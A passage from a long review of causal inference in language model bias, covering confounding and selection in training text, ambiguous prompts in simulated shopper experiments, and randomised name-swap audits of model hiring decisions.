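The name affects the model's output only when the advantage isn't stated, as if the model were inferring the advantage from the name. In the market where employers respond to the name itself, adding facts about the applicant's background would not close the gap. A model trained only on names and outcomes would be the same in both markets.

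### Shared language in training text and test questions

Training text can also share a cause with the questions researchers use to test a model. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, drew a graph of this for tests of factual knowledge, in which a model fills in the blank in a sentence, such as one about where Michael Jordan was born. The hidden variable, which they call the linguistic distribution, is the set of habits that determine how people put a fact into words. These habits shape both the training text and the test questions.

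The supposed cause in this graph is the choice of model, and the effect is the test score. Three back-door paths connect them:

- model ← training text ← linguistic habits → wording of the question → score;
- model ← training text ← linguistic habits → names for people and places → score;
- model ← training text ← source of the text → facts chosen for the test → score.

When Cao and colleagues asked BERT-large, a small model from 2018, which languages a person speaks, its accuracy ranged from 3.90% to 65.44% across questions with the same meaning. Changing the name for the United States also changed the model's answer. It gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America".

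The evidence for the third path comes from an intervention on the training text. BERT scored higher than GPT-2 on a test of facts from Wikidata, a public database closely linked to Wikipedia. BERT had been trained on Wikipedia and GPT-2 had not, so BERT's higher score might reflect its training text. Cao and colleagues trained both models further on the same 99,000 sentences from the Wikipedia passages behind the test. The gap between BERT-large and a GPT-2 model with the same number of layers shrank from 16.5 points to 9.4.

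The habits themselves are unobservable, but the wording of each question is on record and blocks the paths. For one type of fact, with m the model, p the wording of the question and v the names used, back-door adjustment gives

P(score | do(model=m)) = Σ_{p,v} P(p,v) P(score | m, p, v).

Cao and colleagues sampled several wordings, treated them as equally likely and averaged the scores. They ranked eight models on 1,000 random subsets of the test. The most common ranking appeared in 5.5% of the runs when each run used a new random wording, and averaging raised that share to 68.5%.

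That is a good reason to average over wordings, but it is little evidence for the graph, because an average varies less than a single score whatever makes the scores vary. New wordings of Wikidata facts also cannot remove the advantage of a model trained on Wikipedia. Moreover, the graph concerns comparisons between models, each with its own training text, while Zhang and colleagues' confounder is supposed to link the prompts and answers of a single model.

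### The effect of word counts on factual answers

If models reproduce correlations in their training text, their answers should depend on how often words appear together in it. Barack Obama's name appears more often with Chicago than with any other place, so a model that relied on these counts would say he was born there. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) estimates the size of such effects without retraining the models. It draws a graph of how facts in the world lead to sentences, counts, a trained model and its predictions, and then applies back-door adjustment.

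To measure the effect of a subject and an answer appearing together in the text, they compared the subject's most frequent co-occurring answer with its second most frequent. They adjusted for the approximate size of the count, using five bins. They also included test sentences with a different meaning, such as one in which Paris is *not* the capital of the blank, to reveal models that ignored everything except the subject.

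BERT-base was 18.54 percentage points more likely to give an answer because it was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text. How often an answer appeared with a phrase such as "is the capital of" had an effect of 12.42 points, and having seen the exact sentence in training had an effect of only 2.95. The effect of appearing most often with the subject ranged from almost nothing for questions about occupations to nearly 58 points for questions about manufacturers. These figures for individual relations are averages over 25 retrained versions of BERT. In untrained networks with random parameters, the effect of appearing most often with the subject was never larger than half a point.

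The comparison with untrained networks shows that the effect comes from training, but not that the counts are responsible. Elazar and colleagues call unobserved confounding the "Achilles heel" of studies like theirs, which must assume that every variable affecting both cause and outcome has been measured. No test can confirm that assumption. For example, a city's fame might make it both appear often alongside many people in the text and be a likely answer to any question about places. The estimate would then attribute some of the effect of fame to the pairing. Elazar and colleagues left a sensitivity analysis to later work.

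### Selection instead of a common cause

Emily McMilin, an independent researcher, argues in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) that some correlations in models come from selection rather than from a common cause. In the paper's example, birth year and sex are independent in the population but correlated among people with Wikipedia pages. If you had to guess the sex of a random person born in 1801, you could do no better than chance. If you knew the person had a Wikipedia page, you would do better to guess a man, because few women of that time could achieve the recognition that leads to a page. The guess would be less certain for someone with a page who was born in 2001.

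A reader of Wikipedia also knows about the world outside it and can distinguish the two. A model trained only on selected text has no unselected cases for comparison, so it learns the correlation as a general fact.

McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, makes the argument precise with a toy model. G stands for gender, W for something unrelated to gender such as a date, S for inclusion in the training text, X for the text and Y for the pronoun to predict. Each N is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

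- G = 10 N₁
- W = 5 N₂
- S = 1 if W + G + N₃ > 20, and 0 otherwise
- X = W + γG + N₄
- Y = γX + G + N₅

The number γ is 1 if the text contains information about gender and 0 if it does not. W and G share no cause and neither affects the other, so their correlation in the whole population is zero. Roughly 4% of cases pass the threshold. The lower a case's W, the higher its G must be to pass, and the equations imply a correlation of about −0.69 between W and G among the selected cases.

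Whether this correlation reaches the prediction depends on γ. The table gives the slope of the best straight line for predicting Y from X, which follows from the equations:

| | All cases | Selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Text settles the answer (γ = 1) | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Text does not settle it (γ = 0) | 0.00 | −0.80 |

When γ is 1, the text directly indicates gender, and selection barely changes the best prediction. When γ is 0, the only path between text and pronoun is X ← W → S ← G → Y. Because S is a common effect of W and G, this path is closed in the population but open among the selected cases, where the pronoun can be predicted only from W. McMilin calls a question "unspecified" if nothing in the text causes the answer, and describes using such correlations as a last resort.

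In the hiring example too, the disparity appears where the prompt leaves the answer open, though it has a different origin in the training text.

### Tests with dates and places

To look for such correlations in real models, McMilin wrote sentences about people of unstated gender, such as one saying that somebody was a teenager in 1953, and hid the pronoun. The sentences varied only in the year or country they named, which should not affect whether the person is male or female. McMilin left out old age because women outnumber men among the elderly in many places.

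*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) found that later years and countries ranked higher in the World Economic Forum's index of gender equality made female pronouns more likely in BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text. The 2024 paper extended the tests to models as recent as GPT-4 Turbo Preview, then the latest. The BERT and GPT families generally showed the same pattern. Model size made relatively little difference over a thousandfold range, and fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences seemed to matter more.

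These results fit the selection account, but a common cause could produce them too. Older documents mention earlier years more often, and they more often use "he" for people in general. The date of writing would then confound the relationship between the year a sentence mentions and the pronoun it uses, even if women and men had equal access to the historical record.

A comparison of BERT and RoBERTa comes closer to testing selection. RoBERTa's training text included web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had shared, while BERT's did not. If unequal participation in Reddit's forums produced a correlation between forum names and gender, the correlation should be stronger in RoBERTa. McMilin found that the correlation and slope in BERT were about a fifth to a tenth of those in RoBERTa. However, some of the forum names were not gender-neutral, and RoBERTa was also trained on more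 text of other kinds. McMilin wanted more robust testing before drawing a firm conclusion.

### Why confounding and selection need different remedies

Selection could also have produced the hiring model. In a third labour market, half the applicants have w names, nobody has a background advantage, and employers hire half of each group. The training text comes from a newspaper archive. The newspaper reports 62% of the cases in which a w applicant gets a job or a b applicant fails to, and 38% of all other cases. With 1,000 applicants, the archive contains:

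| | Got the job | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| w name | 155 | 95 |
| b name | 95 | 155 |

A model trained on the archive predicts 155/250 = 0.62 for w names and 95/250 = 0.38 for b names, exactly as before.

Adjusting for the background advantage corrects the association in the first market, but the newspaper market has no such advantage to adjust for. To correct the association there, a researcher needs to know how often the newspaper reports each kind of case. Dividing each count by its reporting rate (155/0.62 and 95/0.38) restores 250 cases in every cell and a hiring rate of 0.50 for both names.

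Leaving the common effect out of the calculation does not help either, because the dataset contains only the cases that were included.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl proved in 2014 that P(Y | X) can be recovered from selected data alone if and only if Y is independent of selection given X, as *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) explains in an appendix. If the newspaper only reported more stories about w applicants, the hiring rate within each group would be unaffected. But it chooses cases by both name and outcome, so the condition fails.

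*Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) deals with cases where causal effects can be recovered only with additional, unselected data. Training text may have both confounding and selection bias, and *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) points out that observational studies with both problems have to solve them together.

Causal structure also matters when developers train a model to ignore an irrelevant feature. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed that the right training penalty depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. For example, a review's star rating may reflect an opinion the reviewer held before writing, while a reader's judgement of the review is a response to the text.

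McMilin concluded that rebalancing could not repair the pronoun predictions without outside data or further assumptions, and tried instead to detect unreliable predictions. The method runs a sentence twice, once with an early date and once with a late one. If the probability of a gendered pronoun changes by more than 0.5 percentage points, the method labels the question unspecified.

In one test sentence, a doctor tells a man that he would be at risk without a vaccination. The hidden pronoun must refer to the man, and the date changed RoBERTa-large's prediction by 0.1 points. In another, the doctor tells the man about going on holiday next week. The pronoun refers to the doctor, whose gender the sentence does not give, and the date changed the prediction by 14 points.

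McMilin reports a detection accuracy of at least 84% for four models. The figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on specified and unspecified sentences, so guessing would score 50%. Winogender, an established set of sentences about occupations, supplied one test, and McMilin wrote a simplified version with one person per sentence:

| Model | Winogender (%) | Simplified (%) |
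|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 84 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on instructions | 85 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5, also trained on human feedback | 73 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 70 | 86 |

Only one model reached 84% on both sets. GPT-4 never raised a false alarm but missed about three-quarters of the unspecified sentences. The method depends on the correlation it is meant to guard against, so it works poorly on models whose pronoun choices depend little on dates.

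### Tracing disparities through training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, which lets researchers compare a model with the text it learned from. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) searched up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. Women were less represented in the text than in the US workforce, so this difference existed before the model was trained.

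The base model, which had only been pretrained, followed the text closely but exaggerated its gender imbalances. Thaler and colleagues measured how far each occupation was from an even split between men and women. The average distance was 25 percentage points in the text (a 75–25 split) and 35 points in the model's output. A model that simply fitted the records, like the one in the hiring example, would not increase this distance. Part of the increase may come from the counting method, which included a generated answer only if all its gendered words were of one gender but did not apply this rule to the corpus.

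Raw word counts can also wrongly predict the direction of a model's bias. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a model trained on hospital notes. The word "refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 words and word fragments in notes about Black patients and 7.75 times in notes about White patients. Yet the model gave lower probabilities to words like this, which describe a patient acting or deciding, when the patient was Black. Counts and predictions differed in direction in 21 of 32 comparisons. This is evidence against the idea that a model repeats whichever word is more frequent for a group. It is weaker evidence against the wider view that common causes and selection in the training text produce bias, because a model predicts a word from the whole sentence, and its probabilities in one context need not follow totals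 over all contexts.

Later training changes the bias again. In Thaler and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned OLMo models mentioned women much more often, and one over-represented women in most occupations. Jobs that people associate with men still had the lowest shares of women. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed a newer model, OLMo 3, through three stages after pretraining: fine-tuning on instructions, training on preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. At each stage, the model wrote stories about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify.

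The odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times those of the base model after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model had chosen a woman half the time, the model would have chosen one about 76% of the time after the third stage. The base model received a differently worded prompt, which might explain some of the first jump. The later versions all received the same instruction, but the uncertainty ranges for their figures overlap considerably.

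Word counts in the fine-tuning text do not explain this rise. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the selected occupations referred to men. The cause could still lie in the data, for example in which answers the preference training rewarded, because Gadhia and colleagues analysed only the fine-tuning text from the first stage. For the older OLMo model, Thaler and colleagues found that the preferred answers were less male-dominated than the rejected ones, which would push a model towards mentioning women.

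Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning more easily by swapping the fine-tuning data between models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. If the biases came from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases.

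Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 0 means no separation between groups and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, but only the pretraining score was statistically significant in this comparison. The result was the same for two other pretrained models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

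Itzhak and colleagues explain the pattern by a "latent bias" that a model acquires in pretraining, with fine-tuning changing how strongly it shows. This bias is hidden, but it mediates between pretraining and output and is not a common cause of prompt and answer. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the training text, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and training method too. Researchers would have to pretrain the same model on different corpora to do that, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

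Researchers could directly observe how the training text affects bias by editing the corpus and training the model again. Small models may make this experiment affordable. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares models trained on a small corpus with BERT. Male words outnumber female ones in both training corpora, and both kinds of model are biased towards men. Small models could be used for the experiment if they also respond to changes in their text as larger ones do.

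## The view that the model fills in circumstances the prompt leaves out

The model trained on the hiring records behaves as if it infers an unstated background advantage from an applicant's name. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that something similar can happen with any prompt that leaves details open. When a researcher changes one detail, the model answers as though unstated details had changed too. On this view, U is a circumstance missing from the prompt, and it can differ between two prompts that the researcher meant to differ in only one respect.

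### Simulated shoppers

Gui and Toubia work in marketing, where some companies now survey language models instead of customers. They chose 40 popular grocery and household products and gave each one 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price. For each product and price, they gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a prompt about a customer who sees the product in a grocery store, and had it fill in "purchase" or "not purchase". They collected 50 answers for each combination. They also surveyed 1,000 Americans, excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each person answered one question about every product, at a random price.

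People bought less as the price rose, but the model's demand curve was an upside-down U, with fewer purchases at very low prices as well as at high ones. The curve had the same shape when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

In separate prompts, the model also filled in the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing brand and the number of days until the product expired. All three rose with the stated price. Such correlations are plausible in real shops, where a low price may mean that a product is about to expire. But changing the price in an experiment does not change what the customer paid last time.

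These circumstances could explain the odd curve. A shopper has a reason to avoid a very cheap product that is about to expire, and less reason to object to a high price if other brands are expensive too. The correlations alone do not prove this explanation, since a model might give an expiry date when asked for one but not use it when answering the purchase question.

Realistic answers don't guarantee a correct effect either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (2026) checked the realism of the answers and the correctness of the effect on the same simulated individuals, and found that the two diverged systematically.

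### Two questions behind one prompt

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. They define a prompting strategy as a function s that turns each question q into a prompt s(q). The strategy is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers, a₁ and a₂, lead to the same prompt:

s(q₁) = s(q₂) = p, with a₁ ≠ a₂.

If the model answers p with a₁, it is wrong about q₂, and if it answers with a₂, it is wrong about q₁. A better model cannot avoid this error, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two questions.

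A prompt that gives a product's price as $4.99 has two such readings:

- What would the customer do if someone set the price to $4.99? The answer is P(buy | do(price=4.99)).
- What does the customer do when the price happens to be $4.99? The answer is P(buy | price=4.99).

Most training text describes prices that shops chose for a reason, so Gui and Toubia expect models to read a price in a prompt as what the price "happens to be", rather than as one the researcher set. Extra detail can make it less clear what the researcher set. If a prompt mentions a price, a soda tax and an article about sugar that the customer has just read, the researcher might have set any of the three.

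The result that Gui and Toubia call an impossibility theorem does not show which reading a model follows. Experimenters would be satisfied with a model that always followed the "set to" reading, even though the prompts would still be ambiguous. The evidence that models follow the other reading comes from the shopper experiment.

### A confounder in the shop, a mediator in the model

Suppose that half of a shop's milk cartons are close to expiry (U=1) and half are fresh (U=0). The shop puts a low price on 80% of the old cartons and 20% of the fresh ones. Customers buy with these probabilities:

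| | Fresh | Close to expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Low price | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| High price | 0.6 | 0.1 |

In the shop's records, customers buy 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50 of the low-priced cartons and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50 of the high-priced ones, so price appears to make no difference. If the shop set prices at random, half the cartons at each price would be fresh, and customers would buy 0.65 of the low-priced cartons and 0.35 of the high-priced ones. Expiry is a confounder that hides this 30-percentage-point effect of price.

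Now suppose that a model learns from these records, some of which mention expiry, and then receives prompts that state only the price. It answers 0.50 for both prices. The researcher chose the price in the prompt, so no carton's expiry date influenced it. Instead, a low price raises the implied chance that the carton is old from 20% to 80%, which lowers the chance of a purchase. The arrow between price and expiry has changed direction:

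- in the shop, price ← expiry → purchase;
- in the model, stated price → inferred expiry → answer.

Both graphs also have a direct arrow from price to the purchase or answer. If the model infers expiry, the inferred value is a mediator between prompt and output. Lowering the stated price adds 30 points directly and takes away 30 points through inferred expiry. The total effect on the model's answer is then zero, and comparing the two prompts measures it correctly. It would be wrong to conclude that a price cut has no effect on the shop's customers.

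Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give a general version of this argument for simulated people. A prompt describes a person by a few attributes l, and researchers then vary a treatment x. In a randomised trial, the treatment does not affect the person's unstated attributes u. In a simulation, their distribution can depend on x:

- randomised trial: Σ_u P(y | x, u, l) P(u | l)
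- simulation: Σ_u P(y | x, u, l) P(u | x, l)

These are the adjusted and observed rates of back-door adjustment within each description l. Lin and colleagues show that the simulated effect equals the true effect plus a selection term, which is −30 points in the milk example. They also note that confounding in the training data creates a path that runs *from* the treatment once the simulation starts.

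Whether to hold expiry fixed therefore depends on the question. A researcher studying shoppers needs to hold it fixed, for example by stating it in the prompt and averaging the answers for fresh and old cartons. This gives the correct 0.65 and 0.35. A researcher studying how the model responds to prices should let inferred expiry vary, because it is a mediator and fixing it removes part of the effect of price.

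The same choice arises with the hiring model. Employers in the first labour market ignored names, so a simulation of that market should hold the background advantage fixed and find no gap. An audit of the model as a recruitment tool should not hold it fixed if real applications leave the advantage out. In that case, applicants with b names receive predictions 24 points lower, whether or not the model infers an advantage. Stating the advantage instead measures how much of the gap would remain if every application mentioned it.

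### Real and simulated participants

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023, revised 2026) defends simulated experiments against Gui and Toubia's criticism. In one of the paper's experiments, a model chose between applicants for a dishwashing job. A minimum wage shifted its choices towards more experienced workers, and the shift was larger when the prompt stated a reference wage of $12. Without that figure, the model may infer a reference wage from what the applicants ask for. Horton and colleagues argue that the prompts are still perfectly randomised, so the experiment identifies the effect of changing them. They think the open question is whether the result carries over to other settings (external validity). They add that human participants would probably fill in a reference wage too.

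People fill in unstated details. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Respondents who read that it was a democracy were more likely to believe that it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. The questions were about the country as it had been ten years earlier, to discourage respondents from treating these features as results of democracy.

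Horton and colleagues are right that randomising the prompt identifies its effect on the model, but the comparison with people covers only beliefs about the situation. A price may change what a human shopper believes about a shop, but it cannot change the shopper's age or past purchases. For a simulated shopper, these are not fixed. Lin and colleagues give the example of two health coaches who talk to the same simulated 30-year-old man. If one coach uses technical language, the model may answer as a serious athlete would, while a more general conversation with the other coach may lead it to answer as a less active man would. They call this user drift. If the simulated man prefers the second coach, the reason may only be that the model is now simulating someone who is easier to please.

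They test for drift with negative control outcomes, which are questions whose answers the treatment should not affect. In one test, simulated Americans of a given age and sex read a statement that stressed either border security or the contributions of immigrants. The main question was how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In separate branches of the conversation, the model answered questions about the person's race, citizenship, politics and other policy priorities. They measure drift as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of answer probabilities, so 0 means the two sets are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

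Most models showed substantial drift, including recent ones such as Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. However, random variation keeps the measure above zero even without drift, and some control questions are doubtful. For example, a statement about national security could easily change how much priority a real person gives to fighting terrorism. Race and citizenship are better controls, because reading a sentence cannot change them.

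### Stating more of the circumstances

Gui and Toubia tried to correct the bias by putting the missing details in the prompt. When they added demographic descriptions of the customers, the average demand curve moved closer to the human one but still differed from it. For Coca-Cola, they also stated the price of a competing brand. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise. Real shoppers often don't notice the competitor's price, so mentioning it in the prompt gave it too much weight. Psychologists call this kind of excessive attention to a mentioned detail focalism.

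In a further test, Gui and Toubia added facts about real survey participants step by step. The error is the average gap between predicted and actual purchase probabilities:

| Facts in the prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic facts | 0.225 |
| The same, plus how readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 18 facts, including attitude to risk | 0.141 |
| 25 facts, including environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
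| 30 facts, including personality scores | 0.193 |

Gui and Toubia suggest that the early additions reduced confounding and the later ones caused focalism. They added the facts in only one order, so the test cannot separate the effect of the number of facts from the effect of their content. Still, it shows that stating a circumstance in a prompt can change how the model reaches its answer, whereas adjusting for it in recorded data leaves the recorded decisions unchanged.

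Lin and colleagues get the extra details from the model itself. They have it generate an attribute of the simulated person, such as income, after each version of the treatment. They then pick one of these answers at random, add it to the description used with both versions and repeat the process. In the immigration survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift in several models, but adding religion and questions closely related to immigration then reduced it. In conversations about books and films, the procedure worked for some models but not others. The estimated effects changed over the early rounds and then settled, but Lin and colleagues did not check them against an experiment on people.

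### Telling the model that prices were random

In surveys of people, Dafoe and colleagues used a story in which an officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survives and the country remains a democracy, while in the other the president dies and the army takes over. Chance decides which happens, so respondents have little reason to infer anything else about the country. This story reduced differences in background beliefs more than stating details did. A lottery for childcare places worked less well, perhaps because winning a place suggested that the firm offered many of them.

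Gui and Toubia apply the same idea by telling the model about the experiment. In the revised prompt, they explain that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer sees only one price. For GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, this reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60%.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on human answers about three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In some runs, they mixed in 10,000 records from Amazon that contained purchases but no decisions against buying. These are the errors:

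| Fine-tuning | Tested without disclosure | Tested with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, without disclosure | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, with disclosure | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, without disclosure | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, with disclosure | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Disclosing the design in both training and testing lowered the error further, from 0.134 to 0.113. Disclosure helped much more when the training data included the irrelevant Amazon records.

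However, the revised prompt does more than disclose the randomisation. The original prompt tells the model to be a customer, while the revised one tells it to be an expert who predicts customers' survey answers. The revised prompt also gives the range of prices, which shows whether a price is high or low. A cleaner test would change the role, the price range and the statement about randomisation separately. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) also raises the concern that describing the experiment may alter the psychological process the model is supposed to simulate.

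Disclosure is also unsuitable for measuring a disparity in ordinary use, because real job applications do not come with a note that someone assigned the name at random. A prompt with such a note could give a better estimate of how employers respond to names while hiding how the model treats normal applications.

### Asking the model what it assumed

If unstated circumstances produce a disparity, asking the model about them might reveal which ones matter. In *Exploring the Jungle of Bias*, Jenny, Billeter and colleagues (2023) tried this with political bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated speakers in US presidential debates and gave Democrats higher scores on average. The correlation between being a Democrat and the score ranged from 0.17 to 0.47, depending on how the question defined a good performance.

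Jenny and colleagues looked for ways that a speaker's party could affect the score indirectly. They defined 103 attributes of speakers, such as clarity and respectfulness, and had the model rate each one in a separate prompt. They then drew a network of the attributes, in which a link from one attribute to another is strong if adjusting for the first weakens the second's correlations with the other attributes. None of the strongest links directly connected party and score, so they concluded that other attributes might account for part of the gap.

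The network is built from correlations, so it cannot show whether those attributes are confounders or mediators. Jenny and colleagues also chose the attributes themselves, and a model that can rate clarity on request does not necessarily use clarity when it scores a speaker. To check this, they put slightly altered ratings into the prompt and found effects on the score that resembled the network's links. This shows how the model responds to a rating in the prompt, but the model may not rely on such a rating when the prompt leaves it out.

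*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) goes further in testing whether a model uses the assumptions it states. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what users say or do even when they are wrong. When asked to describe users who wanted personal advice or a judgement on their behaviour, models most often used the phrase "seeking validation". Cheng and colleagues then found patterns of internal activity that matched the stated assumptions, and strengthened or weakened those patterns. Strengthening the pattern for validation-seeking made answers more validating, but strengthening the one for objectivity-seeking unexpectedly made them more evasive.

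They caution that the patterns may reflect related features of language or an unidentified mediator. Statements by GPT-4o and Gemini also helped locate the patterns inside Llama models, so a stated assumption may describe how a capable model would read the prompt rather than what a particular model used. Asking models for their assumptions can also change the result, since models sometimes became more sycophantic after stating them. Lin and colleagues avoid that problem by asking in a separate branch of the conversation.

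A model might not infer a circumstance at all. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (2024) draws a causal graph in which a user's background affects the response. But *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces the effect of cues through a model's internal activity, does not claim that the model first infers an identity. If the shop's records never mentioned expiry, a model trained on them would still answer 0.50 at both prices, without representing expiry internally.

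## The view that randomised prompt edits measure bias without a hidden variable

An auditor can measure how much a name changes a model's answers by sending the same prompt with different names and comparing the answers. The auditor does not need to know whether the model infers anything from the name. Supporters of this method argue that no unobserved variable can confound the comparison, because the auditor decides which name goes into each prompt.

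### Why random assignment removes confounding

In the hypothetical hiring market, a background advantage U influenced which names applicants had. In an audit, a random number generator picks the name, or the auditor sends every application once with each name. U then has no influence on X, so no arrow enters X, and each value of U is equally common with every name. As in any randomised experiment, the observed rate needs no adjustment:

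P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x).

The auditor can therefore estimate the effect of the name by counting answers, without recording U or even saying what it is.

A hidden variable may still have affected how the model responds to names by shaping its training text. The audit's result rightly includes that influence. For the model trained on the hiring records, the audit would correctly measure the name's effect as 24 percentage points, even though employers in that market ignored names. Front-door adjustment would have nothing to correct in such an audit, though this argument does not cover prompts from ordinary users.

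### From fictitious résumés to prompts

The design comes from labour economics. Researchers had compared the jobs and pay of Black and White workers with similar recorded skills, but employers see more about applicants than researchers do, so unrecorded differences might explain any gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning names to nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, which they sent in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They took distinctive names from birth records and dropped those, such as Jerome, that many people did not recognise as Black. Résumés with White names received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with Black names. A White name increased callbacks by as much as eight more years of experience did.

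For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25%. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but the companies differed widely, with some favouring men and others favouring women.

An employer who received the same résumé under two names might notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent different résumés to each advertisement, and Kline and colleagues waited a day or two between pairs of applications. A language model that reads each prompt in a fresh conversation has no record of earlier prompts. An auditor can send it identical applications under both names, repeat each prompt to average out the randomness in its answers, and collect tens of thousands of decisions at little cost.

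### Ratings of teaching applications

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They used 801 files, each containing a résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview. GPT-3.5 first rated the original files from 1 to 5. It gave the top rating more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to White applicants, but more often gave White applicants a rating of at least 4. These comparisons could not separate bias from differences in qualifications.

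Gaebler and colleagues then made eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, pronouns and titles, and picked the applicant's college at random from three large Texas universities. When asked for the applicants' race and gender, the models usually gave the intended answer.

The eight models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones, with smaller racial gaps in two models from Mistral. The differences Gaebler and colleagues plotted are no larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), tested 11 models. Gaebler and colleagues calculated that the gaps would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, and most where an employer hired only applicants with the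 top rating. Repeated ratings of a single file varied by around half a point, so gaps this small are visible only in averages over many files.

The pattern in GPT-3.5 persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. They suspect the pattern comes from later training meant to correct bias, but did not test this.

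### Screening decisions by 14 models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) published a much larger audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, in June. They took 6,006 entry-level US job postings and generated four pairs of fictitious applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model was shown one applicant at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. Gao and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable token every time instead of drawing one at random.

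Only pairs with two different decisions contribute to the gap. With GPT-3.5, only the White-named applicant got an interview in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named one did in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. These are the results for seven of the 14 models, where positive gaps favour White names or men:

| Model (release) | Only White name chosen | Only Black name chosen | Race gap, points (95% interval) | Gender gap, points |
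|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 381 | 527 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 |
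| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model with a statistically significant preference for White names and the only one with a significant preference for men. After a correction for the number of models, seven of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names and the other six showed no clear gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, favouring women by 5.80 points.

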